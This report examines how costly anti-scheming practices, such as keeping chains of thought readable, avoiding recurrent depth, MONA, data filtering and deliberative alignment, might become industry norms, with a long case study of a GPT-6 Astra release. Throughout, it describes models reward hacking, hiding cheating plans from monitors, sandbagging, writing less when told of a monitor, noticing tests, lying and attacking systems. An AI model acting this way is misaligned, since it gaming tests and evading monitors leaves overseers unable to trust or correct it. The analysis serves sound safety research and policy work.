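# How costly training practices against scheming could become an industry norm

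## Scheming, costly training choices and why a developer hesitates to go first

Scheming is a form of deception in which an AI model behaves well in training or testing to advance hidden goals that its developers do not intend. Researchers have proposed several ways of training and building models that might make scheming less likely, or at least keep it detectable. These anti-scheming practices usually have a capability cost, meaning the performance, computing power, money or time that a developer gives up by adopting them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete closely enough that each has reason to worry about bearing this cost alone. A practice becomes an industry norm when most frontier developers follow it, expect one another to follow it, and face some penalty for dropping it.

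### How a model could come to scheme

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word "schemer" only for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. More recent work often uses the word more broadly. In *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026), a scheming model complies strategically under oversight and pursues its own goals when it believes nobody is watching. Carlsmith gives the everyday example of a job candidate who says "I'm just so excited about widgets". A candidate who truly loves widgets would say the same, so the interviewer learns little from hearing it.

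Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which gives it language, facts and many skills. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automated rule grades each attempt, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The grade, or reward, depends on what the model did, not why it did it.

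Carlsmith's concern is that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well, so a high score is weak evidence about which goal the model has. In 2023 Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that standard methods had made goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than a human. Carlsmith also saw reasons for comfort, since training might alter a schemer's goals even while it plays along, and a schemer has to do extra reasoning that an honest model can skip, which could hurt its scores.

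The experimental evidence is newer and mixed. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave an open model some individually harmless traits, such as a drive to help as many people as possible over time and knowledge of how oversight works, without ever showing it how to scheme. They then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for good work and for obeying a company rule. Every graded episode was monitored, so obeying only when watched earned the same reward as always obeying, and the model moved sharply towards obeying only when watched. Control models without the implanted traits showed no such behaviour in two of the three test environments. Ordinary reward training can therefore amplify an existing tendency to scheme, but it is still unclear whether it creates one.

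### Reasoning that overseers can read

Much of the current interest in preventing and detecting scheming centres on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step of computation, a limit researchers call its depth. To go further, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, as a person does with a hard sum.

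*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text is informative. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass a calculation up through a stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as written text, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. The text is still an incomplete record, because a model may do some relevant reasoning internally, and a harmful act that takes little thought may leave no trace.

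Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Recurrent depth threatens it by reusing the model's layers several times for each word, which lets the model do more reasoning without writing it out. Hashim notes that the design is commercially attractive because the developer gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses it. Scale may also reduce monitorability, even without a change of design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from two admittedly imperfect proxies, that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the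 properties that support monitoring are already weakening.

### Five practices and their costs

Five practices come up repeatedly in this literature. The evidence that they affect scheming itself is uneven and, for most of them, indirect.

The simplest of these choices to describe is to leave the chain of thought alone, neither rewarding nor punishing what it contains. Davies and Bearman stress in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) that penalising suspicious thoughts may teach a model to stop writing them down while it continues the behaviour. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". A developer that follows this advice loses a way to make the reasoning shorter, tidier or less embarrassing,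 and perhaps safer too, since Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that some direct supervision of reasoning could improve a model's goals.

Restraint is also harder than it sounds, because training pressure can reach the chain of thought indirectly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists ways this happens, including accidental leakage of the reasoning into the grading and the fact that one model produces both the reasoning and the graded answer. A blanket ban might also forbid useful training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe a reward for chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output, which improved monitorability in all three of the deliberately degraded models they tried.

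A developer can also decline to build designs that reason without text, such as recurrent depth. This keeps scheming noticeable but doesn't change a model's goals, and the developer gives up whatever efficiency the design would have brought. There is a similar tradeoff for models that do write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so a developer could run a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one. That takes more computing power for the same result, and OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax".

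Another proposal changes what the reward measures. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action that maximises r + V, where r is the immediate reward and V is the expected sum of all later rewards. Because V counts later rewards, the model can learn to set up a trick now that earns reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) replaces V with A, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future, made without seeing the outcome. The model can still follow long plans, but only those whose steps a human or AI overseer finds sensible.

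In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, a model first wrote checks for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Under ordinary training, it learned to write checks so easy that anything would pass. Under MONA, it received a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The drawback is that a model trained this way will also fail to learn good strategies that its overseers cannot follow, and Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of the day because the dangers from those systems were limited. Their experiments concern cheating on rewards, which is related to scheming but distinct from it. They are relevant to scheming because Carlsmith suggests that training on tasks with shorter horizons might reduce the risk, since a schemer needs goals that extend beyond the current task.

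Filtering training data acts much earlier. The idea is that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI may come to behave like the AI in them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining small models on different mixtures of text. Removing most discussion of AI reduced the share of questions on which the model picked the misaligned option from 45% to 31%. Leaving that discussion in and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. The average score on seven capability tests was 0.49 with unfiltered text, 0.48 after filtering, and between 0.45 and 0.47 with the added documents.

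Those drawbacks are small, but the test used two-option questions on models far too weak to carry out a scheme, and nobody knows how the effect scales. Another use of filtering has so far only been suggested. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions removing material on evaluation methods such as honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), so that a model learns less about how its overseers monitor it.

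Finally, a developer can train directly against covert behaviour by putting the model in situations where it could hide something and rewarding it for being open. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that such training has reduced deception substantially, but raises the worry that the models also learned to scheme more carefully. If so, the damage to the developer's own tests would be a bigger drawback than the extra training, because a low rate of observed deception could then mean either that the model is honest or that it is cautious.

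### Who benefits and who pays

If one of these practices lowers the chance of a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including rival developers and people who never use the product. But only the developer that adopts it ends up with models that are a little slower, more expensive or less capable than those of a rival that did not. Every developer might prefer that all of them adopt the practice, yet each may still hold back, which economists call a collective action problem. Davies and Bearman see this problem in the current market, where most frontier developers appear to regard monitorability as important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will do the same.

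Going first also improves safety less than it seems to. A careful developer reduces the risk only from its own models, and some of that reduction is lost if customers move to a less careful rival. Developers do have a commercial reason to prevent scheming, since a developer whose model deceives its customers will lose some of them. That reason may be enough to justify a practice with small drawbacks, but it is unlikely to justify one with large drawbacks, because the worst harms would fall mostly on people outside the company. Tice and colleagues advise designers of safety methods to keep both capability loss and complexity low, because developers are more likely to use such methods.

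### Matching the mechanism to the cost

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo worry that models which do not reason in human language might perform comparably for less money, and that developers would then switch for fear of being outcompeted. They call the whole cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable the "monitorability tax", and argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on how this cost compares with the benefit to society.

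If the tax is low, voluntary agreement among the companies may be enough. A higher tax makes defection more tempting and calls for domestic policy, either a legal requirement that sufficiently advanced models have a monitorable chain of thought or a softer incentive such as a condition in government contracts. But a government may fear that domestic rules will push development abroad or make its own industry fall behind. An international agreement then becomes necessary, and the United States and China would both have to see it as in their interest. Delaney and colleagues also recommend that, whatever the tax, developers publish monitorability evaluations, governments prepare the means of verification, and outside researchers look for ways to monitor the next generation of designs in case the current ones cannot be kept.

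*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a blog post by one of the three, puts rough numbers on this. In an informal survey of technically minded AI safety people, the median guess was that reasoning without text would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached general human-level ability, though answers varied enormously. The post's own guess is that coordination fails somewhere above a threefold efficiency penalty. If both guesses are right, the voluntary route will not work for this practice in the long run, and the other routes may not either. An agreement that held for some years and then collapsed could even backfire, because developers would put their accumulated computing power into the newly permitted designs and capabilities might jump dangerously fast.

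These figures are guesses, as the post acknowledges. Nobody can measure the tax until models that reason without text outperform those that write their reasoning out. Developers will learn its size first, from private experiments, and a company that wants to avoid a rule has reason to overstate the tax. Still, the framework is useful for practices other than the one it was written for. If filtering lowers a frontier developer's benchmark average by only about one point, a shared recommendation might be enough to spread it, whereas a ban on an architecture that cuts costs by a factor of ten would need much more force behind it.

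### Four questions for any mechanism

Whether a mechanism changes what developers do depends on what it requires, who can verify compliance, who bears the cost, and what happens to those who refuse.

The wording of the requirement matters because a developer told to "keep reasoning readable" would judge its own success. An inspector could check whether a developer follows the rule "compute no reward from the chain of thought," but that rule would also prohibit the kind of training that Bakker and Anwar propose.

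Most of these practices are hard to verify because they leave little trace in the finished product. A customer cannot see what a company filtered out of its training data, for example. Architecture may still be verifiable. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators confirm a company's figure for how much sequential computation its models can do without writing anything down. Interviews with employees, backed by a channel for whistleblowers, might be enough to do this without the company revealing the design.

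The developer may bear the cost, pass it to customers through higher prices, or recover it from taxpayers if a government pays extra for a compliant model. A developer that refuses may lose nothing, or it may lose some reputation, a public contract, its insurance cover or the right to sell the model.

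## Keeping model reasoning readable: a shared norm tested by GPT-6 Astra

Keeping the chain of thought readable has come closer to being a shared norm than any other practice proposed against scheming. OpenAI ran the experiment that started this in March 2025, researchers from rival companies published a joint paper that July, and the industry's association issued a recommendation in January 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is considerably harder to monitor than its predecessor.

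### The experiment behind the norm

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as making the program exit early with a code that signalled success, so the remaining tests never ran. The researchers had a weaker model, GPT-4o, check the chain of thought for signs of cheating, and it caught far more of it than a monitor given only the actions.

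They then built the monitor's verdict into the reward, so the model lost reward for thinking about cheating. A small amount of this training made the model cheat less and do more real work. After more of it, the model still cheated at a substantial rate, but its plans to cheat disappeared from the written reasoning. A developer cannot easily tell when a model has reached that state, because its reasoning looks the same as an honest model's. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if a developer has to give up some performance.

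The experiment concerned cheating on tests and involved no long-term hidden goals. It is relevant to scheming because penalising visible intent rewards concealment.

### From a position paper to an industry recommendation

Korbak and colleagues appealed to the whole industry to follow this advice. Their paper has 41 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Four other people endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Baker was an author, as were OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who publicly disagreed with each other about Astra a year later.

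In the paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer might return to an earlier saved version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or use the system card to explain why it adopted an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought. They also said a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in the model's goals, and warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

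None of this was binding. No company signed, and the authors said in a first-page note that they spoke for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, went further by calling its recommendations "industry norms". It repeated the request for published tests and advised against training chains of thought to look nice. It also said that, all else equal, developers should choose architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other ways of inspecting a model's internal workings offer similar insight.

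A developer can easily choose the more readable of two designs that perform equally well, so a norm is only needed when the less readable one is faster or cheaper, a case that "all else equal" does not cover. The Forum did give one example of a tradeoff, in which a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It gave no guidance for larger gains in capability or smaller losses in legibility, and it added that other considerations might override several of its recommendations.

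Not every developer has adopted the norm, either. No employee of a Chinese developer co-wrote the paper, and some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, openly train on reasoning text. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek described rewarding the model for keeping its chain of thought in a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also graded both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content. Baker and colleagues warned against a similar practice two months later.

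### A worked example of the cost

In December 2025, OpenAI studied the monitorability tax by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer worked when the large model would otherwise have run at low reasoning effort.

A rough calculation with invented model sizes shows where the cost comes from. A transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it writes, so a model with 200 billion parameters needs about 400 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters can match its answer by writing 8,000 tokens. The smaller model needs about 800 trillion operations, so the developer pays for twice as much computation and the overseer gets eight times as much text.

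The developer could instead spend the doubled budget letting the large model think longer. OpenAI found that this would usually yield a little more capability and less monitorability, so a developer who picks the small model gives up some performance as well as money. The small model also takes longer to respond, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. If it writes each token twice as fast, the customer in this example still waits four times as long.

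OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, so the tradeoff could look different elsewhere. Still, the study shows why commercial pressure works against readable reasoning. Customers want quick answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page advertises that the model outperforms its predecessor on a test of computer use in about 47% less time per task. Many things contribute to speed, but shortening the chain of thought is one of the simplest ways to increase it.

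### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and listed the fall in monitorability among the most important safety facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly thirty pages on the subject.

In the main tests, Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Astra also generally scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw everything, but it scored higher when the monitor saw only actions.

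Most of the drop came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing at all. At longer lengths the gap mostly closed, except in two sets of tests where the testers had introduced something that shifted Astra's answers. In those tests, the chain of thought gave a plausible independent reason for the answer and didn't mention the influence. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol had more openly called it a way around the rule. Some of the improvement on actions is also less reassuring than it looks. In one exercise both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily.

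The largest changes are in what Astra can do when a tester tells it to shape or hide its reasoning, or prevents it from writing any reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about the form of its chain of thought, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI's test) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such instructions (AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI's test) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
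| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the chain of thought catches, when the model has orders to hide them (OpenAI's test) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

These tests might, for example, require a model to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning. Astra could do this while solving a physics problem. When told not to think about a trivia question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly. Neither behavior is harmful, but a model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to control what a monitor sees. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

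AISI's figure for mathematics may be too high, because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data. AISI had little time, did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and drew no conclusion about how well Astra can be monitored overall.

For anyone concerned about scheming, the most worrying result is that Astra became harder to monitor without being asked to evade the monitor. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When the instructions did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When a message mentioned such a monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning.

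Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a particular problem because developers use test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system, which also covers actions, caught almost none of this sandbagging from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

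Other results were better. A monitor that saw the whole record caught every attack on the decoy and nearly every act of sabotage in another test. Astra also failed to hide long calculations inside unrelated text. When OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it could not solve without writing out its work, a monitor with the whole record always noticed. For now, Astra seems able to evade monitors mostly when the misbehaviour takes little written reasoning.

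OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that Astra stays within safety and security limits more reliably than Sol. Its evidence included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The lower count could mean that Astra behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to detect. In a revision six days after the launch, OpenAI advised readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of its monitoring. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it measured as substantial evidence either way. At one high setting for reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples had included a remark that it was being evaluated.

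### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which passes text repeatedly through some of a model's layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI applied this design to part of the architecture, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the price of frontier models.

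OpenAI's researchers objected to the alarm but did not deny using the technique. They said the company had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4, a model from 2023. The system card's section on data and training did not describe the architecture, so when Astra launched, outsiders could not check Pachocki's upper bound against a published design. He promised more detail later.

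Hashim quotes Greenblatt's reaction to the first report, which was that if true it might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. The concern was mainly about what would follow Astra. Once a developer has built a model with a few loops, it can add more, and a model with enough loops could reason almost entirely without text. Several of the experts Kahn cites feared that OpenAI had made the technique respectable and that competitors would take it further.

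In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models had autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what happened. Investigators would lose that ability if models' reasoning became unreadable. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused OpenAI of apparently violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

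That red line is hard to find in the documents. The Forum had asked developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, and Astra still needs one. A developer could double a model's depth, argue that it had stayed within the recommendation, and use the same argument for the next doubling. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another author of the 2025 paper, was not very worried about twice the depth of GPT-4 but thought the risk of sliding towards a large number of loops was very serious. This seems to be the strongest version of the criticism, and it applies as much to the vague norm as to OpenAI.

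Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that confused reporting could start a race towards models nobody can monitor. Rivals who believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning would have less reason to keep their own models' reasoning readable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki was in an awkward position because he was an author of the paper that had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. The EU's code of practice now directs developers to send that report to a regulator.

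In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) did not dispute that monitorability was declining, but he attributed the decline to a combination of factors other than architecture. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their steps.

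### Why readability is falling

OpenAI published a fuller study of the causes in November 2026. Its authors included Pachocki and Korbak, who had worked on it while at the company. The study tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control one. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a model that on average gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

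This partly supports Pachocki. Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so a developer that follows every recommendation in the Forum's brief could still see its models become less monitorable as they improve. In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence for the link and calls on every frontier developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

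But the study doesn't rule out recurrent depth as a problem. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to reason without a chain of thought, which AISI found had risen more than eightfold. The November study found that architecture can affect this ability, but how much of Astra's increase came from recurrent depth remains unclear.

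The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have changed. In December 2025 OpenAI examined two of its large training runs and found no material loss of monitorability, but cautioned that much larger runs might be different. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly graded the chain of thought to any significant extent, so avoiding that practice was evidently not enough to prevent the rise.

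Developers may have to take more active steps to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI is looking into training that encourages monitorability without teaching concealment, and Bakker and Anwar's proposed method is an early candidate. It repaired degraded models and also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

### How far the norm held

OpenAI did much of what the 2025 paper recommended. It built a suite of 13 evaluations, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code for other developers to use. OpenAI also published unflattering results about its most important product on the day the product was released.

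The norm against training on reasoning also seems to have had some influence, since companies do not usually investigate and announce breaches of rules they consider unimportant. After discovering that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, OpenAI investigated the effects and published an account. Anthropic has reported a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

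It is hard to say how much of this came from peer pressure. OpenAI relies on chains of thought to monitor its own models, and some of the people who wrote the norm also run the relevant research there. The company might have done most of this without a joint paper.

Disclosure was also incomplete. OpenAI reported how monitorable Astra was, but the public learned about recurrent depth from a leak. Outside evaluators also lacked full access to the models' reasoning. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it was supposed to receive were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, and Apollo could not compare Astra with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. The five indicators proposed for system cards, discussed later, are meant to make disclosure more complete.

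The norm had least effect on the decision to deploy. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh monitorability, and OpenAI did, but a substantial decline in it did not stop or visibly delay the release. OpenAI now runs monitors on all of Astra's work with tools, at what it describes as a significant compute cost. These monitors read the available text but do not make the model write more of it. If OpenAI limited recurrent depth to protect readability, it gave up some efficiency for the sake of the norm, but outsiders could not tell how much.

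The norm produced tests, public results and some restraint in training, and it gave critics a shared standard to appeal to. But it did not make any frontier developer forgo a release, and the only visible penalty for falling short was criticism. OpenAI released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, less than eleven weeks later.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The promise is stronger than anything in the 2025 paper because it suggests that some level of monitorability could block a model. The card did not specify the limit, and without a number and an agreed test, neither rivals nor regulators could tell whether OpenAI had crossed it.

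## Anti-scheming training and when to write a technical standard

A technical standard is a written specification precise enough for an outsider to judge whether a developer has followed a practice. A standard for anti-scheming training would have to state the kind of limit that OpenAI left open when it released Astra. That precision is also a risk, because a standard written before researchers understand a practice can commit a whole industry to the wrong one. The best-known attempt to train scheming out of a model helps show whether it is too early to write a standard for this training.

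### Teaching a model rules against covert action

The method is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI first used to make models follow its safety policies. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI adapted it to scheming in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They began with a short list of principles: a model should take no covert actions, be open about its reasoning and intentions, and refer conflicts between principles to a human. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini learned to "read and reason about a general anti-scheming spec before acting".

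*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the general method. A reasoning model receives a task and the relevant principles, then writes a chain of thought and an answer that apply them. The developer removes the principles from the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the principles unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a grader that can see the principles rewards answers that comply with them. In OpenAI's original version, the grader did not see the chain of thought, because rewarding reasoning that looks good might encourage deceptive reasoning.

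Schoen and colleagues trained on a narrow range of situations and tested on 26 evaluations that differed from them and included more than 180 environments. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly. One evaluation gave the model an impossible programming task and checked whether it would submit the work as finished. In another, the model was told that a high score would make it lose some of its abilities and keep it from being deployed. In a third, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could refuse it upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking.

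After anti-scheming training, the average rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. Both rates fell about thirtyfold, on tests unlike the training.

Some of the remaining failures were serious. Trained models sometimes cited principles they had made up, including one that called for scheming, and some reasoned correctly that they should not lie and then lied. The covert actions were also fairly simple. Schoen and colleagues treated them as a proxy for scheming and did not study a model that already had hidden long-term goals and a reason to fake good behavior during training.

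### Models that notice the test

A bigger problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Schoen and colleagues varied whether a model's reasoning treated the scenario as an evaluation, and found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common.

This effect could be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 16% of the runs it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the measured rate is 0.8 × 16%, or 12.8%. If training then makes it suspect a test in 95% of runs, the measured rate drops to 0.8%, even though the model still acts covertly in 16% of the runs it believes are real. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that greater suspicion of tests caused part of the reduction they measured.

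Later work has made the numbers harder to interpret. In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They studied o3 without the anti-scheming training and found that its remarks about being in an alignment test had risen from 2% to 20.6% during training that was meant only to improve its capabilities and included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the trend, because the model also reasoned more about oversight in tests where the length of its reasoning barely changed.

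OpenAI's usual alignment training did not reliably remove reasoning about grading or oversight. On the impossible programming task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% of runs to 58.3%. On the test that penalised high scores, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. From the log results, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its suspicions down.

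Counting such remarks may therefore understate the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on documents about evaluation design scored as safer without ever mentioning that they might be in an evaluation. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) considers whether models are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they think a grader rewards. It concludes that reinforcement learning probably increases reward-seeking, and that long reasoning about the evaluation makes it hard to tell why a model acted as it did. Models from companies other than OpenAI have the problem too. Apollo's *Scheming research* page reports that Meta's Muse Spark, tested in May 2026, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen.

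These follow-ups are mostly about measurement. None of them repeats the anti-scheming training on a newer frontier model and shows that the improvement holds in situations the model believes are real. Both trained models would have met a standard that allowed covert actions in fewer than 1% of test runs, but so would a model that had merely become good at spotting tests. A standard that required deliberative alignment itself would be easier to check in a developer's records, but it would make every developer pay for a training stage whose effect outside tests is unknown.

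### Why anyone would standardise early

The main argument for acting early is that developers can easily give up something they have not yet built. Once a developer has designed its training around a technique, hired people to improve it and sold products that depend on it, following a rule against the technique means abandoning all of that. If a standard is agreed beforehand, each developer also knows what its rivals will be expected to do and can plan on them bearing the same burden.

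An early standard could also prevent mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeatedly training against its models' chain of thought, which it had meant to avoid. The post notes that such failures are mostly embarrassing while models are not very dangerous, but that models will become more dangerous. A standard could require automatic checks on what information reaches the grader, which would be useful even if researchers still disagreed about exactly when training on reasoning does harm.

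The argument against a standard is that it is hard to change once adopted. Auditors learn to check a particular method, customers ask for it by name, and a developer with a better method has to explain why it doesn't comply. Standards also favour measurable properties. If certification depends on a covert-action score, developers will work on improving the score, and a model can score well by recognising that it is being tested.

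### Trying both arguments on one rule

"Never train on the chain of thought" is probably the rule closest to ready for a standard. It is short, it was easy to adopt early, and there is good reason for it, because in a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model punished for suspicious thoughts learned to hide them. But taken literally, the rule would ban deliberative alignment, whose first stage trains a model to reproduce written reasoning.

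It would also ban the method of Bakker and Anwar, which rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the answer that follows it. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an output. The reward for one pair is

log P(output given its own chain of thought) − log (average P(output given each chain of thought in the group)),

divided by the length of the output. Suppose the model answers a question four times and one of the answers is the single token "yes". If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If "yes" is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning tells an overseer nothing about the answer.

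The method caps the reward for chains of thought that are already informative, so training concentrates on uninformative ones. It also penalises the model for changing the output that follows a given chain of thought, which discourages it from inventing a private code. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor flags.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on open-weight models that had become harder to monitor for different reasons. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and its average monitorability on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

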